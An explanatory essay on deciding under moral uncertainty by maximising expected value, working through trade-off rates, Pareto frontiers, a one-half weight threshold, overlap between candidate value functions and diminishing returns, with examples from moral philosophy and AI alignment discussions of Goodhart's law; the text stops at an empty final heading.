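# Maximising expected value over uncertain human values: how far it protects against catastrophic trade-offs

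## What does it mean to maximise expected value over uncertain values?

Maximising expected value over uncertain values is a rule for making decisions without knowing which account of what matters is correct. The chooser lists the accounts that might be right, gives each a probability, scores every option under every account, and takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. Moral philosophers discuss the rule as a guide for people who are unsure which ethical theory to follow. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, discuss it as a design for machines whose makers cannot write down human values exactly.

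Suppose an agent must decide whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. It knows that flooding would bring cheaper power and steadier water to the towns downstream, and would kill nearly everything that lives in the valley. It does not know how to value these effects, and it considers ten accounts of their value equally likely. Nine differ only in the weight given to health, income and leisure, and on each of them, to use illustrative numbers, flooding scores 56 out of 100 and leaving the valley alone scores 50. On the tenth, wild animals matter as much as people, and flooding scores 0 while leaving the valley alone scores 50. The expected value of flooding is 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 0 = 50.4, compared with 50 for leaving the valley alone, so an agent that maximises expected value floods the valley.

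That may be the right decision. People often accept a one-in-ten chance of a bad result for a likely gain. But someone who gave the agent ten accounts instead of one, hoping that doubt would make it careful, has not made it much more careful. How far does averaging deter an option that is disastrous on one account and somewhat better on the others?

### Utility functions, candidates and weights

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure the relative strength of these preferences by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting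 the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, then Bangkok is 0.75. If they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does k·u + c for any positive k and any c.

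Averaging utilities requires more than a ranking of prizes. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. If the utilities show only the order of the prizes, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing any preference between them. The second gamble then has the higher average, 5.

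Call each utility function that might correctly describe what matters a candidate, and call the probability that it is the correct one its weight. The weights sum to 1. For an option a, the weighted average over n candidates is

U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a)

where uᵢ(a) is the utility of the option under candidate i and wᵢ is that candidate's weight. The same set-up appears in current work on AI: Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat each ethical theory as a function from actions to real numbers and attach to each a credence, or degree of belief, with the credences summing to 1.

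Adding a constant to one candidate's utilities raises the average of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't change the choice. Multiplying one candidate's utilities by ten can change it, because this has the same effect on the choice as multiplying that candidate's weight by ten. The formula therefore has no definite meaning until somebody has put the candidates on a common scale, which is a hard problem in itself. For now, we will assume a shared scale from 0 to 100.

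With three candidates and a third option, the valley decision might look like this:

| Option | Only people now alive matter (weight 0.5) | Future people matter too (weight 0.3) | Wild animals matter as much as people (weight 0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 80 | 70 | 0 | 61 |
| Build a small dam | 70 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Leave it alone | 30 | 40 | 90 | 45 |

For the small dam the sum is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 63, the highest average, so the agent chooses it even though it is not the best option under any of the three candidates. Defenders of the rule hope for this kind of compromise, but the margin is thin. If the score for flooding under the first candidate rises from 80 to 85, flooding's average becomes 63.5 and the agent floods the valley, even though flooding still scores 0 under the third candidate.

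### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Weighted averages come from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when the facts are uncertain. A 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the theory. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of 0, and drug A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would do better.

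Jill knows what she wants for her patient but lacks a fact. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives a matching case in which the facts are known but the values are uncertain. Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, both survive with a welfare of 49 each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. On the first view, the three options (Anne, Charlotte, split) are worth 50, 0 and 49; on the second, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. The averages are 50, 50 and 73.5. Splitting the vial has the highest expected value by a wide margin, even though another option is slightly better on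 each view.

No medical test would settle Susan's doubt. She could know everything about chimpanzee physiology and still not know how much Charlotte's welfare counts.

Some philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected value. They call this rule maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. MacAskill and colleagues argue for it largely by challenging anyone to find a relevant difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that it can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet someone who hasn't worked it out would be sensible to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is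 7. They also describe a woman who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

This is an argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty the same way. MacAskill and colleagues say that if the right theory of choice under factual uncertainty gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the right theory for moral uncertainty should too. They assume a plain average to keep the exposition clear. The analogy with π doesn't show that an agent should be risk-neutral when one of the risks is catastrophe.

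The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject maximising expected value over uncertain values. They hold, with variations, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on that person's beliefs about the facts, but not on their beliefs about morality. Weatherson objects that a person who hedges between moral theories cares about rightness as such, when they should care about the people and animals affected. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a decent person cares about both. The view is also difficult to put into practice, because someone who is unsure which moral principles are true cannot follow the advice to act on the true ones.

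### Following the most probable theory instead

The obvious alternative to averaging is to follow the most probable theory, an approach philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Michael Aird's *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* (2019) compares the two rules using an example in which Devon chooses between a fish curry and a tofu curry. Devon gives 25% probability to a theory on which fish suffering matters and 75% to one on which it does not. The fish curry scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, while the tofu curry scores 5 on both. Devon would choose the fish curry under My Favourite Theory but the tofu curry under MEC, because the fish curry's expected score is 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15, which is lower than the tofu curry's 5.

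The same sum can include uncertainty about facts. In a follow-up, *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* (2020), Aird asks whether Devon can be sure that one purchase causes that much suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that the purchase has only a 50% chance of causing any. The fish curry's score on the first theory rises to −40 and its average to −2.5, which is still below 5.

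My Favourite Theory ignores the size of what is at stake and, less obviously, its verdict can change when a theory is split into versions. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Her favourite theory permits the killing. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids the killing is now her favourite, though she has learned nothing that bears on the case. The weighted average avoids this problem because two versions that assign the same utilities to the options at hand contribute exactly what the single theory did (0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6).

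A natural fix is to choose the option most likely to be right, found by adding up the probabilities of the theories that favour each option. This solves Sophie's problem but not the first fault. In the ten-candidate valley case, flooding has a 90% chance of being right, and it would keep that 90% however terrible it was on the tenth account. MEC would at least reject flooding if it scored badly enough on that account. With a score of −10 instead of 0, flooding's average would drop to 49.4 and the agent would leave the valley alone.

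### The Pareto frontier

The weighted average does entirely rule out choosing an option that is worse than another under every candidate. For example, on a graph with utility under one candidate on the horizontal axis and utility under another on the vertical axis, four options might sit at P (90, 20), Q (70, 70), R (20, 90) and S (50, 50). Q is above and to the right of S, so switching from S to Q is a gain under both candidates. No option is above and to the right of P, Q or R, so any switch from one of them that brings a gain under one candidate brings a loss under the other. Such options make up the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of what is possible.

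If every weight is above zero, the option with the highest weighted average is on the frontier. If it were not, some other option would be better under at least one candidate and no worse under the rest, so its weighted average would be higher.

Extreme options can also be on the frontier. A fifth dot, T, at (100, 0) would be on it because no other option does as well under the first candidate. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, T averages 80, P 76, Q 70 and R 34, so the agent picks T, which is worth nothing under the second candidate. Choosing an option on the frontier guarantees that the agent gives up value under one candidate only when doing so gains value under another. The agent can still give up everything one candidate values in return for a little more of what another values.

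### Before and after the right candidate is known

Jill's choice can be judged by what she knew or by the facts. Prescribing drug A was right given what she knew, but it was in fact a mistake, because one of the other drugs was a perfect cure. Both standards also apply to choices under uncertain values, and much of the disagreement about averaging comes from switching between them.

Before anyone knows which candidate is correct, the natural measure of a policy is its weighted average, and flooding the valley beats leaving it alone by 50.4 to 50. But the value actually gained or lost depends only on the correct candidate. If that is one of the nine, the agent gained 6 points, and the tenth candidate's score of zero was not a real loss because that candidate was mistaken. If the tenth is correct, the agent destroyed everything of value that was at stake. People may agree on all of these numbers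 and still disagree about whether the decision was acceptable.

Gains and losses often average out over many decisions when the uncertainty is about facts, but they do not average out in the same way when it is about values. A doctor who treats a thousand patients by expected utility will lose some gambles and win others, and the results will tend towards the average. When an agent makes a thousand decisions under the same ten candidate sets of values, the same candidate is correct every time, so if it is the tenth, every decision that went against it was a loss.

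Szabo and Modgil mostly read the weights as the proportions of a population who support each theory. On that reading, there doesn't have to be a single correct theory for later inquiry to reveal, and a low score can represent a loss to a real group of people. The sum is the same, but accepting the loss can no longer be defended on the grounds that it will probably turn out to be imaginary.

### Where the question arose

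Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and the Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers returned to the problem late in the twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions dates sustained attention to it from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). These philosophers mostly ask what a conscientious person should do when faced with a few theories and a few options.

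In AI alignment, the worry was instead Goodhart's law, the tendency of an imperfect measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. An AI system that pursues an imperfect description of human values looks like a severe case. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, argued that ordinary expected utility maximisation can handle this problem, provided the utility function includes everything the designers know and everything they are unsure of, including the fact that people care about things nobody has yet identified.

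In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) doubted that a weighted mixture of roughly correct utility functions is safer to optimise than any one of them, since the mixture is itself another roughly correct utility function. The mixture might make an agent hedge by discouraging actions that are terrible under one candidate and only slightly better under another. Demski thought this incentive "fairly weak", because the agent will still do something terrible under one candidate if that brings a moderate gain under many others. He did not conclude that averaging is the wrong rule, but in the discussion below the post he objected that the case for it was unclear, and said one would want a clear case when the optimiser is very capable.

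## How large a harm will the weighted average accept?

The weighted average accepts a loss to one candidate whenever the other candidates gain enough to outweigh it. The required gain depends on the losing candidate's weight, and a short calculation gives the exact figure.

### The trade-off rate

Suppose an agent can switch from one option to another. The switch costs candidate i a loss of L points and brings every other candidate j a gain of gⱼ points. The loss lowers the weighted average by wᵢL, and each gain raises it by wⱼgⱼ. The agent switches if, adding up over all the candidates except i,

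Σ wⱼgⱼ > wᵢL

When all the others gain the same amount g, the left-hand side is (1 − wᵢ)g, because their weights sum to 1 − wᵢ. Dividing both sides by wᵢg gives

L/g < (1 − wᵢ)/wᵢ

The right-hand side is the trade-off rate, the loss to candidate i that the average allows for one unit of gain to each of the others. It equals the odds against candidate i being correct.

In the reservoir example, the account that values wild animals has a weight of 0.1, so the rate is 9. Flooding the valley gains 6 points on each of the other nine accounts, which offsets a loss of up to 54 on the first. The actual loss is 50, so the agent floods the valley. If flooding had scored 55 instead of 56 on the nine accounts, the gain of 5 would have offset a loss of only 45, and the agent would not have flooded it.

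Gains are usually unequal, so the agent has to add them up one by one. In the version with three candidates, choosing flooding over the small dam gains 10 points under each of the first two candidates (weights 0.5 and 0.3) and loses 50 under the third (weight 0.2). The weighted gains total 5 + 3 = 8 and the weighted loss is 10, so the agent builds the small dam.

The table gives the rate for several weights. The last column shows how many points, on a scale from 0 to 100, each of the other candidates must gain to offset candidate i's loss of all 100 points.

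| Weight of candidate i | Trade-off rate | Gain that pays for a total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 11.1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 900 |

At a weight of 0.01, an improvement of little more than one point for everyone else is enough to justify the worst outcome on the scale. The rate is also very sensitive to small changes in low weights. Lowering a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the rate from 49 to 99, and few people could say whether they find a moral view 1% or 2% likely.

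Decision analysts usually choose such rates deliberately, to express what the decision maker cares about. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for doing less well on another, and describes 12 mistakes people often make in choosing one. Under MEC, the rate between cheaper power and harm to wild animals follows from how probable it seems that wild animals matter, rather than from anyone's judgement of how much harm the cheaper power is worth.

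The rule protects well when opinion is almost evenly split. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This person gives 51% to the view that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, so that holding back is slightly wrong. They give the other 49% to a view on which causing the harm is gravely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless to act on the 51% view. Taking the weighted average also rules out the harm, because the trade-off rate for a weight of 0.49 is about 1.04, and a grave wrong is much more than 1.04 times as bad as a slight one. But if the second view had a weight of only 5%, the rate would be 19, and the average would favour causing the harm unless doing so was more than 19 times as wrong as holding back.

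An improbable theory can decide the choice if its scores differ far more between the options than the other theories' scores do. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use the case of a runaway trolley that will hit X people unless someone diverts it towards one. Utilitarianism scores doing nothing at −X and diverting at −1. A theory that counts only the harm an agent causes scores them at 0 and −1. If these scores are comparable and utilitarianism has a weight of c, the weighted average favours diverting when c(X − 1) > 1 − c, or c > 1/X. With 100 people on the track, any weight above 1% is enough.

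Ecoffet and Lehman think a good rule should respond to the stakes in this way. But this helps an unlikely candidate only when its potential loss is many times larger than the potential gains, and a scale with a lowest value limits how large that loss can be. Once the other candidates stand to gain more than the figure in the last column of the table, no harm to candidate i can stop the agent.

### A rate of exchange, not a share

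Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* claims that the incentive to hedge is real but weak, and the arithmetic supports this. The trade-off rate is finite for any weight above zero, so the agent will not accept a serious harm in exchange for small enough gains. But the rate climbs steeply as the weight falls. With ten equally probable candidates, the agent will accept a loss of up to 9 units on one in exchange for a gain of one unit on each of the others. With a hundred, it will accept a loss of up to 99. Adding candidates to make the agent more careful therefore also makes it more willing to harm any one of them, unless some of the additions object to the same things.

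Demski also claims that a weight sets "a ratio at which trade-offs can occur" and does not entitle a candidate to a share of the resources. In the discussion below the post, he gave the example of an AI that assigns equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. The AI has no reason to turn half the universe into each. It might look for an object that works as both, but such an object may need more material than either. Suppose the AI can score 100 on one goal and 0 on the other, or 45 on both with the hybrid. The averages are 50 and 45, so it makes only paperclips or only staples. It would make the hybrid if that scored 55 on both.

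*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that, for almost every set of positive weights, all the options that maximise the weighted sum have the same scores on every objective, so they share a single point on the Pareto frontier. That point may be a compromise or an extreme, depending on the shape of the frontier. Giving a candidate a weight of 0.3 does not mean that it gets 30% of anything.

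Economists who study fair division treat a guaranteed share as a requirement separate from maximising the total, which often fails to provide one. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) consider how a group should divide something like meeting times among several options. They propose that each of n people should get an option they like at least 1/n of the time, and that a like-minded group should get one at least in proportion to its size. If six members of a club can come only on Mondays and four only on Thursdays, the second standard requires at least 40% of the meetings to be on Thursdays. The utilitarian rule, which picks whatever the most people like, puts every meeting on a Monday, so the four Thursday members never attend even though they have 40% of the total weight.

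Even equal weights can produce very unequal results. *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) gives an example in which a manager assigns jobs to two repairmen who earn the same however much they do. A quarter of the jobs are in the first man's town, a quarter in the second's, and half in a third town, where a job takes the first man 5 units of effort and the second 4. To minimise total effort, the manager gives the second man every job in the third town as well as those in his own. His expected effort per job is then 2.75 and the first man's is 0.25, whereas tossing a coin for each job would give them 2 each. The one-unit difference in the third town decides who does half the jobs. If the first man took three eighths of the jobs there, the second would be no worse off than with the coin, and the total would rise only from 3 to about 3.19.

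### The one-half threshold

Is there any weight at which a candidate is sure of getting something? Put every candidate on a scale from 0, for the worst option available, to 1, for the best. (Whether this is a good way to make candidates comparable is a separate question.) Now start from candidate i's favourite option, which scores 1 on its scale, and ask how far below that the agent might go. The other candidates can gain at most 1 each by a switch, so the average will accept a loss to candidate i of at most (1 − wᵢ)/wᵢ. Whatever the agent finally chooses, candidate i's score is at least

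1 − (1 − wᵢ)/wᵢ = 2 − 1/wᵢ

This floor is above zero only if wᵢ is more than one half. It is about 0.33 at a weight of 0.6, 0.67 at 0.75 and 0.89 at 0.9.

The formula guarantees no more than this. Suppose candidate i has a weight of 0.6, and its highest-scoring option scores 1 for candidate i and 0 for the others, for a weighted average of 0.6. An option that scores 0.30 for candidate i and 1 for the others averages 0.58, so the agent rejects it. If that option scored 0.35 for candidate i instead, it would average 0.61 and the agent would choose it.

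Below one half, a candidate can lose everything. Give candidate i a weight of 0.4, and let the agent choose between these options:

| Option | Candidate i (weight 0.4) | All the others (weight 0.6) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate i's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A compromise | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| The others' favourite | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The agent takes the last option, although the compromise would have given every candidate more than half of what it could have.

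Demski reached the same threshold in what he called a first-pass analysis. He argued that a correct utility function with a weight below one half might get its lowest possible score, because some option was good enough for all the others that it was worthwhile for the agent to "take the hit". Armstrong replied that this holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources. The floor does not depend on this assumption, but a candidate with a weight below one half may do much better than the floor when the assumption fails.

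The guarantee is of limited use because it covers only a candidate with a weight above one half. Weights sum to 1, so at most one candidate can qualify, and it is the one the agent already thinks most likely to be correct. If ten accounts of the valley's value are equally probable, the guarantee covers none of them. People who hope that uncertainty will make an agent careful are usually worried about the less likely accounts, which the guarantee does not cover.

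The floor is also measured from the worst option available. If the options under some candidate range from human extinction to a flourishing world, an option that scores one third of the way up could still be a catastrophe.

The worst case might be rare, since there may be many options with a high average, and it would take bad luck for the best of them to be terrible for one particular candidate. Demski answered that nobody can say how unlikely this is without assuming something about what highly optimised options look like, and he doubted that any convenient assumption would hold. One commenter on the post suggested that the correct candidate need not be on the list, as long as some candidate there would veto whatever people would veto. But an agent that averages only adds a candidate's objections to the total as low scores, which does not amount to a veto when the candidate's weight is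 below one half.

### How much does overlap help?

Demski himself thought the worst case was too pessimistic, because plausible candidates for human values have a lot in common. Each got its weight by matching human intuitions or predicting human behaviour, so an option that is very bad under one will often score badly under others too.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose every rival of candidate i is a mixture, with a fraction c of candidate i's own utilities and the rest from something unrelated:

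uⱼ = c·uᵢ + (1 − c)·vⱼ

where vⱼ is any function with values between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the rivals share nothing with candidate i, and at c = 1 they are identical to it. If we put this into the weighted average and collect the terms in uᵢ, they come to

[wᵢ + c(1 − wᵢ)]·uᵢ

The expression in square brackets is candidate i's effective weight. It consists of the candidate's own weight and the part of everyone else's that works in its favour, and it can replace wᵢ in the formula for the floor. For a candidate with a weight of 0.2, the results are:

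| Overlap c | Effective weight | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

So the guarantee begins when c exceeds 0.375. For a candidate with a weight of just 0.01, that threshold rises only to about 0.495. If rivals share more than half of what a candidate values, the candidate's own weight hardly affects whether the guarantee holds.

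The rivals also don't all have to overlap equally with candidate i. If candidate i has a weight of 0.2 and one rival with a weight of 0.4 shares four fifths of its utilities, that rival adds 0.32 to candidate i's effective weight. The total is then 0.52, just over the threshold, even if the other rivals share none of candidate i's utilities.

These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on the model's assumption that each rival gives some value to everything candidate i values. Real candidates are more likely to agree about most things and differ completely about one. The account that values wild animals might agree with the other nine about health, income and leisure, but also value the animals. That is a large overlap by any ordinary measure, yet the other nine give the animals no value, so what happens to the animals affects the average only through a weight of 0.1.

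The model also assumes the overlap is the same for every option. In the comments on his post, Demski agreed that candidates learned from the same data should be hard to satisfy separately, but he thought this was not "quite helpful enough". Two candidates may agree about every case people have judged but disagree about one nobody has seen. Such disagreements matter more as an agent searches further from familiar options.

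The results also depend on how each candidate's utilities are scaled. Suppose candidate i has a weight of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.45, and the unrelated part of every rival is the exact opposite of candidate i, so that vⱼ = 1 − uᵢ. Each rival's utility is then 0.55 − 0.1uᵢ, a weak preference against whatever candidate i favours. The agent chooses candidate i's favourite option, as the model predicts. But if each rival's scores are stretched to run from 0 to 1, that weak preference becomes as strong as candidate i's own. Because the rivals have four times candidate i's weight between them, the agent then chooses the option candidate i ranks lowest. Only an overlap of more than 0.5 rules out this reversal.

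### Copies and near-copies

Splitting a candidate into identical copies, which are rivals with complete overlap, changes no decision, as with Sophie's two versions of utilitarianism. The trade-off rate also stays the same. If a candidate with a weight of 0.2 becomes two copies with 0.1 each, both copies lose equally, so their weights count together and the rate is still 0.8/0.2 = 4. The rate for a single copy, 0.9/0.1 = 9, would apply only if all the other candidates gained, including the second copy.

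Moral theories that are nearly identical combine their weights in almost the same way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Tracy gives 2% weight to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ only in how much more those benefits matter. Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. In a weighted average, the 98 versions have a combined weight of 98%, so utilitarianism prevails only if it has more than 49 times as much at stake as each of them.

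Pooling is what we want here, because Tracy is 98% confident in the general view and unsure only about its details. It goes wrong when the weights depend on how somebody drew up the list of accounts. Suppose the designers of the reservoir agent add ten more accounts that value only health, income and leisure, in slightly different proportions, and then make all twenty accounts equally probable. The probability of the account that values wild animals falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and its trade-off rate rises from 9 to 19. Flooding the valley used to require a gain of more than 5.6 points on the other accounts, but a gain of 2.7 is now enough, even though nobody has learned anything about animals.

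Demski was thinking of candidates in this position when he wrote that those which strongly dislike an extreme option may still be on the agent's list and "just happen to be out-voted". A rule that ignored numbers would avoid this problem, but it would also ignore real support. Aziz and colleagues examine an egalitarian rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible and treats any number of people with identical preferences as one person. Extra copies have no effect under that rule, but 98 people who agree also count for no more than one who doesn't.

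The designers could instead fix the weight of the general view first and then divide it among its versions. The nineteen accounts that leave out animals would share a weight of 0.9, and the rate for the twentieth would stay at 9 however many versions there were. The designers would have to decide which accounts are versions of the same view and which are real alternatives, and they could not decide that from the utilities alone.

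## When does averaging share resources, and when does it sacrifice a candidate?

Whether a candidate with a weight below one half loses everything depends largely on how its utility changes as it gets more of what it values. Armstrong objected to the one-half threshold because utility is often not proportional to resources. For example, a person needs the first few litres of water a day to survive, but might use the two-hundredth on the lawn. This is called diminishing returns, where each further unit of a resource adds less utility than the one before. A candidate with diminishing returns may gain so much utility from the first units that it receives some of them even at a low weight.

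### Dividing one resource between two candidates

Suppose an agent controls a river and has to divide the water between the towns downstream and the valley's wildlife. Under one candidate, with a weight of 0.9, only the towns' water matters. Under the other, with a weight of 0.1, only the wildlife's does. Let x be the towns' share, so the wildlife gets 1 − x.

If utility equals the share of water, the weighted average is

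0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

This rises all the way to x = 1, so the towns get all the water. They would also get all of it if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49.

If utility is the square root of the share, the average is 0.9√x + 0.1√(1 − x). At the best split, moving a little more water to the towns adds exactly as much to the average as it takes away. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), so the best split satisfies

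0.9/(2√x) = 0.1/(2√(1 − x))

Therefore √x is nine times √(1 − x), so x = 81(1 − x), which gives x = 81/82. The towns get about 98.8% of the water and the wildlife gets about 1.2%.

If utility is the logarithm of the share, its slope is 1/x. The condition becomes 0.9/x = 0.1/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.9, so the towns get 90% and the wildlife 10%.

All three curves belong to a family that economists use to describe attitudes to risk. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same family to AI training. The slope of utility at a share s is s^(−γ), where the number γ (gamma) sets how quickly returns diminish. For any γ above zero, the weighted slopes are equal when each candidate's share is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/γ.

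| γ | Utility of a share s | Towns (weight 0.9) | Wildlife (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | √s | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | ln s | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | −1/s | 75% | 25% |

So a weight of 0.1 gives a tenth of the water only if utility is logarithmic. As γ increases further, the split approaches equal shares whatever the weights are.

The square root and the logarithm both become infinitely steep as the share approaches zero, so the wildlife always gets some water if the agent can divide it as finely as it likes. They differ when the agent must choose between whole projects. With square roots, the best split has a weighted average of about 0.906, and giving everything to the towns has one of 0.9. A canal that left the river dry would therefore beat the best split if, by cutting leaks, it delivered 1.3% more water than the towns would get from taking everything without it.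 With logarithms, any option that leaves both with some water beats one that leaves the wildlife with none, however much the towns gain, because the logarithm of the wildlife's share falls without limit as the share approaches zero, making the weighted average minus infinity.

Making the loss unlimited at zero stops the agent from cutting a candidate's share to nothing, but still allows it to cut the share to almost nothing. Cutting the wildlife's share from 10% to 1% lowers the average by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, and increasing the towns' water by 30% more than makes up for this. The rule also fails when outcomes are uncertain, because an option with even a one-in-a-billion chance of drying up the river also averages minus infinity. If every option carries some such chance, the agent can't rank them.

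### Paperclips and staples

If utility is proportional to resources, the Pareto frontier between the towns and the wildlife is a straight line. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* examines a frontier of this shape and finds that the weighted sum selects one end or the other, except at a single pair of weights where every point ties. If the frontier sags inwards, so that compromises score worse than a mixture of the extremes, the weighted sum never selects a compromise. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) varies the weights on such a frontier, and the chosen design jumps from one end to the other.

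Demski's choice between paperclips and staples can have a frontier like this. With equal weights and no hybrid object, the AI is at the exceptional tie, because turning half the universe into each averages as much as turning all of it into paperclips. Suppose a hybrid takes k times as much material as a paperclip or a staple. If there is enough matter for M paperclips or M staples, making only paperclips or only staples averages M/2, and making hybrids averages M/k. The AI therefore makes hybrids only if k is less than 2, and otherwise gambles on a single goal.

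With diminishing returns, the AI would split its resources between the two goals when no good hybrid exists, instead of gambling on one. If utility is the square root of the number of objects, making only paperclips averages 50% of the highest possible score, while using half the matter for each kind of object averages about 71%. The hybrid would still have to take less than twice the material to be worth making.

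### Would each side agree to the gamble in advance?

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argued that the one-sided policy is sometimes what both sides should want. He imagined a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. One candidate gives it a point for every turn on the left-hand square, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right-hand square, with an empty square in between. The robot gives the left-hand candidate a weight of 50.1% and the right-hand candidate 49.9%, so it goes left and stays there forever.

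An agent that cares only about the right-hand square would choose the one-sided policy if it had to decide before anyone knew which candidate would have the higher weight. It would do so even though the policy looks like a bad way to treat a candidate with nearly half the weight. If both candidates are equally likely to have the higher weight, the one-sided policy gives the agent a half chance of a point on every turn. If the robot instead moves back and forth, it spends half its time crossing the middle square and is on the right-hand square only one turn in four. An agent that cares only about the left-hand square would make the same choice. The two agents would disagree with the result only after learning the weights.

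The comparison is less one-sided if the robot crosses only once. Over 101 turns, it could spend 50 on the left, one in the middle and 50 on the right. Each agent would then be certain of 50 points, compared with an expected 50.5 from the gamble. If their utility is linear, both agents would agree to the gamble in advance, but each would gain only half a point in expectation. Even slightly diminishing returns could make them prefer the certain 50. With square-root utility, for example, sharing is worth about 7.1 to each agent and the gamble about 5.0.

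The agreement also requires each candidate to have the same chance of ending up with the higher weight. Armstrong pointed out that this condition fails if the method for learning values favours simple answers, because the correct account of human values is probably complicated. In the reservoir case, nobody expected the account in which wild animals matter to end up with most of the weight, so by its standards there would have been little reason to accept the gamble.

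Armstrong then changed the available squares to show how much the outcome depends on the frontier. A new square worth 0.7 to the left-hand candidate and 0.5 to the right-hand one averages 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left-hand square, so the robot goes to the new square and both candidates gain. But if the new square is worth 1.5 to the left-hand candidate and −0.1 to the right-hand one, it averages 0.70, and the robot goes there even though this leaves the right-hand candidate worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

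Armstrong also gave the robot diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. This value declines very slowly, but he showed that the robot still keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as both weights are above zero and it values later points slightly less than earlier ones. Another turn on the square with the higher weight eventually becomes worth less than a turn on the other.

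The robot can take a long time to leave the favoured square. With natural logarithms and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it has no reason to leave until 0.9/(ln n + 1) falls below 0.1, which takes about 3,000 turns. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it takes more than 10⁴² turns. An unlikely candidate would therefore get nothing in practice when returns diminish this slowly, even though it is protected in theory.

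### A budget for a thousand variables

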